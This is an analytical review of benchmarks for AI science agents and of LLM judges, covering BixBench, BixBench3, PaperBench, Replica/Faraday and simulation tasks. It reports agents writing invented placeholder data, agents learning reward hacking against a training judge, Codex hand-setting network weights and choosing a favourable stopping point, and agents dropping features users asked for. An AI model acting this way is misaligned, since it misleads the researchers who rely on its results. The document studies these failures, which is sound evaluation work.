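Bioinfoysis, which had the highest score in September 2026, is a scaffold in which several agents share a plan, a memory of earlier results and 78 "skills", or written procedures for common analyses. Its developers also ran it with GPT-5.4, which scored 79.0% with all the skills and 42.4% with none. The skills alone don't explain the whole difference, since the separate GPT-5.4 Agent in the table scored 73.2%. Bioinfoysis depends on its skills, so removing them probably made the rest of the scaffold work badly.

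The 82.4% result should also be treated with some caution because the Bioinfoysis team checked the reference answers to all 205 questions against its own calculations. The system may have adapted to the benchmark's conventions in the process. Even so, general-purpose agents now score above 70%, so they can answer most of these questions.

### Choices that the question does not mention

In the study of bacteria in 60 flasks, the number of genes counted as more active at 35 °C than at 25 °C depends on how large a difference must be to count, how the analyst corrects for testing thousands of genes, and whether the statistical model allows for the amount of sugar. Two careful analysts could get different numbers, and a benchmark with one reference answer would mark at least one of them wrong.

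The Bioinfoysis team found many cases like this in BixBench:

- A question asks for a number of genetic variants, but the same variant can fill several rows of the table. Counting rows and counting distinct variants give different answers.
- In a study of swarming bacteria, the reference analysis fits a curve after dropping the two pure strains at its ends, and the question does not mention this.
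- A question concerns the severity of COVID-19, but the reference analysis takes each participant's worst adverse event of any kind, including reactions at the injection site.
- The file of chromosome lengths for the zebra finch is identical to the one for the jackdaw, so an analysis can run without an error and still mix two species.

In the COVID-19 and finch cases, an agent could do the right analysis and lose the mark.

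The team used its own system for part of this audit, so some of the errors it reported could be the system's own mistakes. The expert review behind Verified-50 still supports the general conclusion. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, report that the reviewers changed the question, the reference answer or both in 17 of the 50 tasks. Tu and colleagues also had five language models check the same 50 tasks. All five identified a reference program that drops two samples without warning, which the human reviewers had not flagged.

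An agent can score 82.4% even if a third of the questions need revision, because a flawed question can still have a predictable answer and some revisions were minor. In one task, the reviewers only added that the answer should be a decimal and not a percentage, although the LLM judge already accepted both. If a third of the whole benchmark needed revision, an agent that got every sound question right would score 66%, and it would need to match the reference on about half of the flawed questions to reach 82.4%. The 50 tasks may also contain a higher proportion of flawed questions than the rest of the benchmark.

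Biomni Lab scored 36 points higher on Verified-50 than on the original. The corrections probably explain part of this, but the two scores may come from different versions of the system, and the 50 tasks may be easier in other ways. Phylo, which makes Biomni Lab, also published the subset. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of how much the flaws lowered scores.

### What an agent has to do in BixBench3

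Koch and colleagues built BixBench3 at the company Edison Scientific, and several of them had worked on the original BixBench. It has 20 tasks, each from a published study, which together require 138 artifacts. The studies span nine areas of biology, and 16 of them measure gene activity.

The agent starts from raw data, usually from a sequencing machine. Sequencing data consists of millions of short stretches of genetic code, which the agent has to match to genes and count. A task has between 7 and 241 GB of raw data, and the average is 67 GB.

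One task concerns the effects of losing the gene *TCER-1* in the worm *C. elegans*. The agent receives sequencing data from normal worms and two mutant strains, with three samples of each. It has to produce 14 files, including tables of normalised gene activity, lists of genes whose activity at least doubled in both mutants, and tables that combine two kinds of RNA. Most tasks require fewer files, and the median is five.

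The instructions for this task name the programs to use and often their versions, give the exact settings for cleaning the sequences, and define a changed gene as one with a twofold difference and an adjusted p-value below 0.05. They also specify each file's name and columns. The agent must choose a sensible default for any detail left open and document that choice. It must also submit a methods report that discloses any failed commands, skipped steps or substitutions.

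Each agent works on a machine with 32 processors, 128 GB of memory and no GPU, and has at most 24 hours. It can install software from approved sites without asking. To access any other web address, it must submit a request with a reason, and a language model decides whether to allow it. The rules permit software documentation and general reference data, such as a species' genome, but not the original paper or its processed results.

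These limits make the answers hard to look up. Memory is also unlikely to help much, because 16 of the 20 papers date from 2025 or 2026 and few models could recall a table with thousands of exact values.

### How BixBench3 compares two data files

A program compares each artifact with the published one, using one or more of four measures. Each measure equals 1 for a perfect match.

**Row and column recovery** is the F1 score for the labels in a table, such as gene names and sample names.

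**Category agreement** applies to labels such as the type of each cell. The program calculates F1 for each cell type and averages the results, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

**Interval recovery** is for stretches of the genome, such as the places where a protein binds. The program matches two stretches if they overlap enough, under a rule that varies by artifact, and calculates F1 from the matches.

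**Numerical agreement** uses the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which the statistician Lawrence Lin introduced in 1989. If x is the list of published values and y the agent's values for the same entries, then

CCC = 2 cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²).

Here x̄ and ȳ are the means of the two lists, var is the variance of each list, and cov(x, y) is the covariance, which measures how much the two lists rise and fall together.

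The more familiar Pearson correlation measures only how close the points lie to a straight line. CCC also requires that line to be y = x, because the denominator grows when the two lists have different means or different spreads. Suppose the published values are 1, 2 and 3:

| Agent's values | Pearson correlation | CCC |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 1 | 0.36 |

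In the last row the means are 2 and 4, the variances are 0.67 and 2.67, and the covariance is 1.33. CCC is therefore 2.67 / (0.67 + 2.67 + 4), or 0.36.

For some artifacts, the program takes logarithms before it calculates CCC, so errors in scale lower the score much less. Gene activity varies widely, so the base-2 logarithms of the published values might have a standard deviation of 3. An agent that doubled every value would then add 1 to every logarithm and still get a CCC of 18/19, or about 0.95.

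### Multiplying the measures

The program multiplies the measures that apply to an artifact, and the artifact passes if the product is at least 0.80. A missing, empty or unreadable file scores 0.

Suppose an agent returns a table of gene activity. Its list of genes has an F1 of 0.95, its list of samples is perfect, and the values have a CCC of 0.82. The artifact score is

0.95 × 1.0 × 0.82 = 0.78,

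so the table fails, although each measure is above 0.80 and their average is 0.92.

Multiplying the three measures works better than averaging them when an agent makes up its results. A table with the right gene and sample names but random values would have a CCC near 0, so the product would also be near 0, while the average would be about 0.67.

The drawback is that artifacts with more measures are harder to pass. A score of 0.80 is enough for an artifact with one measure, but an artifact with three equal measures needs at least 0.93 on each.

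A task's score is the share of its artifacts that pass, and a model's overall score is the average over the 20 tasks. Each artifact in a task with four files therefore counts for 1.25 percentage points of the overall score, while each one in the worm task counts for about 0.36. An overall score of 0.48 means that roughly, but not exactly, 48% of the 138 artifacts passed.

### Where the 0.80 comes from

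Koch and colleagues wanted a pass to mean that an artifact supports the same main biological interpretation as the published one. They chose 25 artifacts from the model GLM 5.2, with scores across the whole range, and asked experts to rate them from 1 to 5. A 5 means a faithful reproduction, a 4 means that the differences are real but do not overturn the main interpretation, and a 3 means that a reader could not draw the same conclusions.

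The ratings agreed fairly well with the artifact scores (rank correlation 0.76), which is good evidence that the scores measure something biologists care about. Artifacts rated 4 or 5 scored 0.80 on average, and Koch and colleagues made this the pass mark.

An average is a strange choice for a pass mark, because some acceptable artifacts must score below it unless they all score the same. If four acceptable artifacts scored 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, the average would be 0.80 and two of them would fail. Some of the failures in the benchmark are therefore probably work that an expert would accept.

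Koch and colleagues take GPT 5.6 Sol's 0.48 to mean that 48% of its artifacts were biologically equivalent to the originals. The true share may be higher, or it could be lower if enough artifacts that an expert would reject score above 0.80. A better pass mark would be the score that best separates the artifacts rated 4 or 5 from the rest, but 25 artifacts from a single model are few for calibrating a test that covers gene counts, cell types and binding sites.

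### Scores and costs

In August 2026, Koch and colleagues published results for 13 models. GPT 5.6 Sol scored highest, at 0.48, followed by Kimi K3 at 0.47, and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.46 each. Koch and colleagues have since added newer models to a public leaderboard. The table shows a selection, with the average cost per task.

| Model | Score | Cost per task ($) | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
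| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.523 | 59.27 | October 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (with fallback) | 0.515 | 65.07 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.502 | 42.33 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.492 | 44.23 | September 2026 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.480 | 33.88 | August 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.470 | 15.34 | August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.406 | 41.17 | August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.369 | 1.18 | September 2026 |
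| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.248 | 129.14 | August 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.35 | August 2026 |

The best score has risen by about four points since August, which is less than one full task out of 20. Small differences between the top models mean little, because each model attempted each task only once in the August test. All 13 models also used the same simple scaffold, and some could probably do better with a different one, given how much the scaffold mattered on CORE-Bench.

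The average attempt in August took 6.8 hours, cost $43 and used 102 million tokens. The most demanding attempts ran for the full 24 hours, cost up to $525 and used up to 1.07 billion tokens. Spending more did not reliably raise scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost the most, more than eight times as much as Kimi K3, but scored about half as high. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.369 for just over a dollar, which is perhaps the most useful result for a laboratory that wants a cheap first attempt.

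Models scored highest on microbiology, evolution and ecology, and immunology, and lowest on neuroscience and cell biology. But the 20 tasks are spread over nine fields, so a field's average can depend on one or two papers.

Koch and colleagues also argue that models with similar overall scores have different strengths. Their example is a task on gene regulation in fruit flies, where GLM 5.2 scored 0.50 and GPT 5.5 scored 0.25. If the task has four artifacts, the benchmark's minimum, these scores differ by one artifact.

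### Large datasets

Scores fell sharply for the largest datasets. Models averaged 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data, 0.34 on those with 50 to 100 GB, and 0.10 on those with more than 100 GB.

Dataset size is a plausible cause of the drop. A large dataset does not fit into memory and takes hours to process, so each failed attempt loses a lot of time. But the published averages imply that only about three of the 20 tasks are above 100 GB, and those studies may be hard for other reasons, such as an unusual kind of measurement or a poorly described method. Testing agents on the same study with all of its data and with a tenth of it would show how much of the drop is due to size.

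An agent's result also depends on the machine it runs on. Koch and colleagues judged that every analysis could be done in 24 hours with 32 processors and 500 GB of disk space, but an agent with a larger machine could make more mistakes and still finish.

### Do errors build up?

Koch and colleagues sort the artifacts by how many steps of analysis separate them from the raw data. Counting the sequences for each gene is one step. Finding the genes that differ between two conditions is usually the second, and finding the biological processes those genes belong to is the third.

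| Steps from the raw data | Artifacts | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 44 | 0.44 |
| 3 or more | 38 | 0.24 |

The paper's discussion suggests that early errors can accumulate more in long chains of analysis. The summary by Koch and colleagues on Edison's website also describes a general decline along the pipeline, but quotes only the 0.30 and the 0.24. The paper's abstract combines the first two groups into a single figure of 0.36, so neither the summary nor the abstract shows the rise at the second step.

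The pass rate rises by 14 points from the first step to the second, even though the second-step files are made from the first-step ones, so errors don't simply accumulate with each step.

Some errors in the first step can cancel out later. Suppose an agent counts 50% too many sequences for every gene in every sample. Its table of raw counts may fail because the difference in scale lowers the CCC. When the agent then divides a gene's activity in the mutant by its activity in the normal worm, the extra 50% cancels out, and the second file can pass. The first-step tables may also be harder to match because they often contain thousands of genes and a column for every sample.

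Another possible reason is that the groups contain different tasks. A study with many second-step files might be easier. The tasks in the third group may also be harder, so its low pass rate is weak evidence that errors build up, even though six of the 13 models did significantly worse there.

A direct test would give agents the correct first-step files and measure how much their later results improve. An easier test would compare the pass rates of later files whose inputs passed and later files whose inputs failed, since Koch and colleagues already have the data.

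### How agents fail

Koch and colleagues had GPT 5.5 read the record of each attempt and label its failures from a list of ten types. Two types were most typical of poor attempts. In the lowest-scoring quarter of attempts, agents stopped before writing all the files about twice as often as they did overall, and got stuck repeating a failing command 2.2 times as often. Among the 65 best attempts, only one stopped early and none got stuck this way.

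In poor attempts, agents also more often had trouble installing software, left out samples, or wrote placeholder data. Koch and colleagues define placeholder data as invented, empty or formulaic values that an agent writes instead of results from the real data, whether or not it discloses this. Such a file usually gets no credit in the scoring, but a scientist without the published results might not notice the problem, because the file has the right name and columns and other programs can read it without an error.

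Using the right method with the wrong settings was less common in the worst attempts than in the others. This does not mean that weak agents chose better settings, because an agent has to get fairly far before it can make that mistake.

The three best models received between 31 and 51 labels each over the 20 tasks, and the two worst received between 102 and 117. The correlation between the number of labels and the score was −0.92. This may overstate the relationship, because GPT 5.5 had a summary of each attempt's grades when it assigned the labels and may have searched more thoroughly for faults in attempts with low scores. The labels are more useful for describing failures than for showing what caused them.

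Claude Opus 5 lost many of its marks through file formatting errors. In one task it replaced required column names such as "col0_tpm" with its own, and the program treated the columns as missing. Similar errors occurred in two other tasks. When Koch and colleagues excluded these three tasks for every model, Opus 5 rose from seventh place to second, scoring 0.455 to GPT 5.6 Sol's 0.458.

This comparison somewhat favours Opus 5, because it removes the tasks on which that model is known to have failed. The published averages imply that Opus 5 scored about 0.13 on the three tasks and GPT 5.6 Sol about 0.60. Most other models used the required names, and in a real project a wrong column name can break the next program. But a colleague could fix the name in a minute, while a wrong analysis might have to be redone, and the score treats both as complete failures.

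### Why the method is fixed

The detailed instructions make it possible to compare an agent's files with the published ones. Without them, an agent could use a different but valid program, get slightly different values for thousands of genes, and fail. The original BixBench often had this problem, even on questions that had a single number as the answer.

A drawback of BixBench3 is that it does not test whether an agent can choose a method. In the flask study, deciding whether to allow for the amount of sugar when comparing temperatures may matter more than running the comparison correctly. BixBench3's instructions would already include that decision. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that agents are beginning to be able to carry out a specified analysis, not that they can decide which analyses are worth doing.

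An agent can also lose marks for avoiding a mistake the original researchers made, as in other tests that compare a rebuilt analysis with the published one.

Other benchmarks make different trade-offs between prescribing the method and marking the results. In ReplicationBench, Ye and colleagues also describe the method, but they mark only a few numbers instead of whole files. In *SciWorkBench*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose how to do the analysis, so a language model has to mark the work against a rubric. Genentech's *CompBioBench v1 Leaderboard* describes avoiding both prescribed steps and open-ended marking by generating or altering the data so that each problem has one right answer.

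OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) presents another benchmark that aims to test judgement rather than the ability to follow a set procedure. According to Koch and colleagues, it uses simulated data that may contain errors, and each of its 129 problems requires three to 13 interdependent statistical decisions. Because the data are simulated, the benchmark's makers know the true value and can let the agent choose its method. But they have to choose which errors to include, and real data may contain errors they did not anticipate.

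## When a language model does the marking

A program can compare BixBench3's data files with the published ones, but marking PaperBench requires reading code, which can take an expert tens of hours per attempt. Even at the 12 hours that Starace and colleagues assume in a cost estimate, marking three attempts at each of the 20 papers by hand would take 720 hours per agent. A language model does the marking instead, so how far the scores can be trusted depends on how often it marks correctly.

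### How SimpleJudge works

PaperBench's judge is a program called SimpleJudge, built around OpenAI's o3-mini. It marks each leaf of the rubric separately, in four steps:

1. It collects the files that matter for that type of leaf. For code and execution leaves these are mainly source code, documentation and settings. For result leaves they are documentation and data files that changed after `reproduce.sh` started.
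2. If the files are too long for the model to read at once, the model sees a list of their names and ranks them by relevance to the requirement. SimpleJudge then keeps the top ten, as far as they fit.
3. The model receives the paper, the clarifications, related requirements from the rubric, the requirement itself and the chosen files. It explains its reasoning and gives a 0 or a 1.
4. A second model, GPT-4o, extracts the verdict from this answer.

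Marking one submission this way uses about 50 million input tokens, because the model has to reread the paper and the code for every leaf.

The second step is a weak point. If an agent puts its training method in a file called `utils2.py`, the judge may never open it, and would then mark a requirement as failed even though the agent has met it. The judge also can't run a function to see whether it works, because it only reads the code.

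### Testing the judge: JudgeEval

To test SimpleJudge, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval by hand-marking attempts to reproduce five papers. Four of the papers are from PaperBench and one is from its development set. Some attempts were new code, and others were modified copies of the original authors' code. The table gives the F1 score of each model's verdicts against the human ones, averaged over papers.

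| Judge | F1, all leaves | Code development | Execution | Result match | Cost per paper ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the marker because o1 cost over twelve times as much for almost the same F1 score. They conclude that o3-mini is a reasonable stand-in for a human marker, though less accurate than an expert.

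The overall figure somewhat overstates SimpleJudge's reliability. It did best on result leaves, where it can compare an output with the paper, and worst on code leaves, where it has to decide whether unfamiliar code is correct. In 2025 agents earned nearly all their marks on code leaves, so most of the published scores depend on the type of verdict that SimpleJudge gets wrong most often. Code-Dev, the cheaper version of the benchmark, uses only code leaves.

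JudgeEval also treats one set of human marks as correct. Experts who mark the same code separately would sometimes disagree, and without knowing how often, it is hard to say how far 0.83 is from the best possible score.

### What errors do to a score

An F1 of 0.83 does not determine how far a score is off, because that depends on which way the errors go. Suppose a judge recognises a share a of the requirements that an agent has met, and a share b of those it has not. If the true score is t and all requirements have equal weight, the expected score is

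a × t + (1 − b) × (1 − t).

As a simple case, let the judge be right 83% of the time on both passes and failures. The formula becomes 0.17 + 0.66t, which gives these values:

| True score (%) | Expected score (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17 |
| 20 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 70 |
| 100 | 83 |

A weak agent scores higher than it should and a strong one scores lower. Their order stays the same, but a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6.6.

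Chance would matter much less than this bias if the judge's errors were independent. An average PaperBench rubric has about 416 leaves, so errors in opposite directions would mostly cancel, leaving a random error of about 2 points per paper. But errors with a shared cause don't cancel in this way, and a judge that overlooks one important file may wrongly fail thirty requirements at once.

PaperBench's own results show that real errors are not symmetric either. If SimpleJudge had a 17% chance of passing each unmet requirement, hardly any agent could score much below 17%, yet o3-mini in BasicAgent scored 2.6%, which the formula would correct to −22%. SimpleJudge must rarely pass a requirement when the code for it is missing altogether. It probably makes most of its errors on code that looks plausible, which is what better agents produce.

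Two judges that are equally accurate overall can therefore give very different scores. If a submission deserves 40%, a strict judge that recognises 70% of passes and 95% of failures would give it 31%. A lenient judge with those two rates reversed would give it 56%.

A judge distorts comparisons between agents most when its error rates depend on which agent's work it is marking. Suppose two agents should both score 40%. The judge recognises 90% of each agent's passes, but it wrongly passes 10% of the first agent's failures and 25% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more convincing comments. The agents would then score 42% and 51%, and marking more papers would only make this false difference look more certain.

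*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) studies successive versions of software and web agents and finds that judge error depends on the agent's version. It concludes that judges help little when two versions are close. It recommends checking close comparisons against reference labels and using judges to decide where to check.

### Newer judges

Current models are better at marking than o3-mini was, but how much better is uncertain because nobody has run them all on the same test. The largest check with human labels is in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* by Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026). They collected 2,458 pairs, each made up of an output and a requirement, with 843 of the pairs coming from coding agents. Two groups of people labelled each pair. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the labels and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

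GPT-5.4 was the best judge on the coding pairs, with a balanced accuracy (the average of a and b in the formula above) of 89.4%. This was close to the human labellers' average of 90.5% against the final labels. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 85.0%, and the weakest of the 18 models reached 61.7%.

These requirements mostly concern whether an agent did the requested task, used its tools properly and followed a project's rules. Deciding whether a training method matches the one in a paper is probably harder. Peng and colleagues also removed ambiguous requirements, which a real rubric may contain.

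The best judges made different mistakes. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding agents and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. Only about 21% of the errors overlapped among the three. GPT-5.4 was also the judge for PaperBench's 2026 scores on all 20 papers, so its strictness may be part of the reason those scores look low, although Peng and colleagues did not test o3-mini.

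Asking the same judge several times helped up to about three to five votes. Further votes hardly helped, because they can't correct an error the judge makes every time. Checking four or five coding requirements in one call saved money but lowered every tested model's accuracy, often by more than 10 points, so SimpleJudge's expensive method of marking each leaf separately looks sensible. Starace and colleagues had tried merging the lower branches of the rubric, which made marking one submission ten times cheaper with only a slight loss of accuracy, but results were worse in other cases.

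### Does changing the judge change the ranking?

Changing the judge usually affects the scores more than the ranking. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks taken from researchers' work, had two models mark the same 9,874 checklist items. They agreed on 93% of the items, but Qwen was more lenient overall. It passed 648 items that DeepSeek failed and failed only 67 that DeepSeek passed, so its pass rate was 88%, compared with 82% for DeepSeek.

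On a subset of 20 tasks, *ARE-bench* also compared how three judges ranked seven agents. The average rank correlation was 0.95 on one of the benchmark's two measures and 0.90 on the other. With seven agents, one or two swaps between agents ranked next to each other would give a correlation of about 0.95, and most of the changes were swaps of this kind.

*EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on building web applications, found much the same. Each of three alternative judges reversed the order of two or three pairs of agents, all among three agents whose scores were within 0.015 of each other on a 0-to-1 scale. The paper also found little sign that judges favour their own family of models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked fifth when it marked its own work and third under two other judges.

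The effect was larger in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026), where replacing the judge significantly changed both the accuracy scores and the ranking of five models on 4,181 mathematics problems. Those problems have exact answers, so an old judge can distort the results even when the marking looks simple.

For PaperBench, this suggests that AiScientist's 10-point lead over simpler scaffolds with the same model would probably remain under a different judge. I am less confident about its 4-point lead over GPT-5.5 in Codex.

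Consistent marking is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because models can share a mistaken standard. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, one judge gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of items. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), two judges from different companies gave closely related scores to analyses by AI agents (rank correlation 0.91). But in *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), where two people and two models marked code that agents wrote to convert neuroscience data, the people agreed most closely with each other, and so did the models, even when the models had a human-written solution to compare with.

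*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a more optimistic result for examinations. Once the judges had a rubric, the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, so small models marked as well as expensive ones. Most of the rubric's benefit came from including the official answer. That fits JudgeEval, where o3-mini did best on the leaves that give it a published result to compare with. A code leaf has no such answer, because many different programs can implement the same method correctly.

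### Training on the judge's score: Replica and Faraday

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to train agents, rather than only to measure them as a benchmark does. This training can reward an agent for exploiting the judge's mistakes.

The Replica training set has 310 tasks from 100 papers. For each task, a model removes one results figure from a paper. The agent then has one hour, using one-seventh of a GPU, to reproduce the figure by running its own experiments. Most of the original experiments are too large for these limits, so the agent has to design a smaller version that tests the same claim.

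PaperBench's rubrics took several weeks each to write, and Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 could not write reliable ones. In Replica, Claude Opus 4.7 writes every rubric from a short set of instructions. It isn't given the original figure, so that the rubric describes the paper's claim and not details such as the range of an axis. Each rubric covers five qualities: how much the figure looks like the original, whether it supports the claim, whether the experiment follows the paper, how much effort the agent made, and whether the agent was honest.

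One rubric concerns a statistics paper from 2000 in which ten small plots should each show a symmetrical U. For the claim, an agent gets full marks if all ten plots have that shape or if it reports the remaining differences. It gets half marks if some curves are noisy or only rise.

The judge is GPT-5.5 in Codex. It has ten minutes to examine the agent's files, the log of the agent's work and the original figure. Unlike SimpleJudge, it can run the code. It scores each quality from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average of these scores.

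Falck and colleagues used this reward to train Faraday, an agent based on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Faraday plans the experiments and instructs Codex to write the code. Codex runs on a model perhaps a hundred times larger or more.

The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the 242 machine-learning tasks that Faraday had trained on, and on 60% of 68 new tasks from papers that apply AI to science. On the new tasks, its average score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. Before training, the same small model with the same coding tool had been the weakest agent in the comparison, so the training clearly raised its scores.

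### How well the judge agrees with people

Falck and colleagues compared their rubric judge with a simpler one that used the same general instructions for every task. To measure noise, they had each judge score 128 attempts eight times. The simpler judge needed eight scores per attempt to be as consistent as the rubric judge was with three.

To test the judges' agreement with people, the researchers chose ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, and 19 experts supplied 76 rankings of six attempts each. Agreement is given as Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

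| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, two runs | 0.66 | 83 |
| Simpler judge, two runs | 0.46 | 73 |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65 |
| Rubric judge and people | 0.19 | 60 |
| Simpler judge and people | 0.15 | 58 |

The rubric judge agreed with itself far more than it agreed with people, so its consistency is not evidence that its judgments are right. When the two judges disagreed about a pair, the experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, but this could be chance (p = 0.109). Falck and colleagues say that the judge "reliably captures human taste", which is more than these results support. But they picked tasks that were hard to judge, and the experts often disagreed with each other too, so agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher.

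*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that those written by one model tend to be consistent with each other but differ considerably from those written by another. Faraday may therefore have learned Claude Opus 4.7's particular criteria for a good replication.

### Better replication or a happier judge?

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple equation:

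judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Averaging three scores, as Falck and colleagues do, reduces noise but does not remove bias. Training can then raise the score by improving the work or through reward hacking, in which the model learns to produce what the judge overrates.

This does happen with rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), models trained on questions about health and research kept getting higher scores from the training judge, while an independent measure of quality rose and then fell. On the research questions, it fell 22 points from its peak. If the judge had only been too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would have risen together.

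Falck and colleagues think their set-up is less vulnerable because the judge examines the whole attempt afterwards instead of applying a fixed test, and because Faraday never sees the rubric. These precautions should stop crude tricks, such as drawing the expected curve without running an experiment. But the agent can still learn from thousands of scores which habits score well, and a judge that can look at anything may still miss the same problems each time.

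The best evidence that Faraday improved is a second study with people. Eleven experts made 41 blind rankings of three attempts, one each by Faraday, Claude and Codex. They put Faraday first in 29 of them (71%), compared with the third expected by chance. This suggests that the judge's high scores for Faraday at least partly reflect quality that experts also see. However, Falck and colleagues included only cases where the judge had scored Faraday's attempt at least 0.2 higher than both rivals', and they acknowledge that the result does not show whether people prefer Faraday on average. Faraday's usual lead is much smaller than 0.2, and nobody has tested whether people can see a difference that small.

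In one of their examples of a real improvement, a small neural network had to learn to produce a regular signal, and the first training runs failed. When Faraday's coding tool started to set the network's weights by hand, Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. Codex, working alone, steered the network towards the right answer and then picked a favourable moment to stop.

However, these examples come from the tasks where Faraday had its largest leads, and the judge's scores are less favourable to it on average. On the training tasks, Faraday scored higher than Claude on visual likeness, support for the claim and effort, but only matched it on following the paper's method and on honesty. An agent that has learned to make results look more complete might produce this pattern, but so might one that simply runs more experiments.

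Bias in the marking is a less likely explanation. GPT-5.5 both marks the work and writes Faraday's code, so it might give higher marks to code in its own style. That could help Faraday against Claude, but not against GPT-5.5 working alone. A better prompt doesn't seem to be enough either. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the instructions for Codex 24 times with access to the judge's feedback, and the scores hardly changed.

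The obvious next test would be to use an independent judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of three models from different companies, and counts a requirement as met only if all three agree that it is. If Faraday's lead disappeared under such a panel, much of it would probably be specific to GPT-5.5.

Another test could use ten papers that Falck and colleagues have already altered. They had a model rewrite each paper so that a figure made a different claim, usually the opposite of the true one. One version claims that a correction step in a popular training method is unnecessary, although the original paper showed that leaving it out can make training unstable. The judge preferred Faraday to Codex on nine or ten of these ten tasks, but nobody has compared its marking of them with human marking. An experiment done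 honestly should often contradict the rewritten figure, so reading Faraday's reports would show whether it reported the contradiction or found a set-up that gave the requested result.

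## Running a simulator: how the task and its scoring differ

In simulation automation, an agent configures, runs and checks a numerical simulator of a physical, chemical or other system. CORE-Bench, PaperBench, BixBench and DiscoveryBench mostly test other skills. A program can compare the numbers a simulator returns without an LLM judge, but scoring is still difficult because a run can finish normally and simulate the wrong system.

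### From a description to a number

Take the flask of bacteria again, and suppose a researcher wants to know the hour at which the sugar runs out. The agent has to work through these steps:

1. **Choose the physical model.** It needs equations for how the sugar spreads and how fast the bacteria consume it. If someone shakes the flask, the liquid may mix so well that spreading no longer matters.
2. **Describe the geometry and the boundary conditions.** These are the shape of the liquid and what happens at its edges. No sugar passes through the glass, for example.
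3. **Set the grid and tolerances.** The simulator divides the liquid into small boxes and advances in short time steps. A tolerance sets when it may stop improving an approximate solution.
4. **Run the solver,** and repair the input if it crashes.
5. **Check convergence,** the state in which refining the grid, time step or tolerance no longer changes the result appreciably.
6. **Extract the quantity.** The computed sugar level may never reach exactly zero, so the agent has to decide what "runs out" means, such as 1% of the starting amount.

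An error in the first two steps is often not visible in the later ones. If the agent models a still flask when the experimenters shook theirs, the solver can converge on the wrong time without a warning.

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) sorts such mistakes by their consequences into benign, loud and silent errors. Suppose a user wants to simulate moving atoms with a time step of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). If the agent uses 1 femtosecond, the error is benign, because it wastes computing time but leaves the result valid. A loud error crashes the program or gives an obviously absurd result, as when the agent sets the temperature to 3,000 K instead of 300 K. If the agent uses a time step of 3 femtoseconds, the error is silent. The run finishes and the output looks plausible, but the computed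 thermodynamics are wrong, and only someone who reads the script will notice.

A program can check whether each input is valid for the simulator. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) points out that this check does not establish whether the inputs fit together or match the request, since an agent can assign a valid material to the wrong region. When an agent tries to repair a run that won't finish, it may also remove the feature that causes the problem, even if the user asked for that feature.

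*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) examines simulation code written by language models and finds errors in boundary conditions, coefficients and whole terms of the equations. In one case, the code sets the diffusion rate through a parameter that the simulator ignores. This did not affect the result, but only because the solution was uniform in space, so there was nothing to diffuse.

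### What changes from the four benchmarks

The agent starts with code in CORE-Bench, with data in BixBench and DiscoveryBench, and with a paper in PaperBench. In a simulation task, the agent may get only a description of a system and a program that can model thousands of other systems just as well. The agent then uses the program to produce the data itself.

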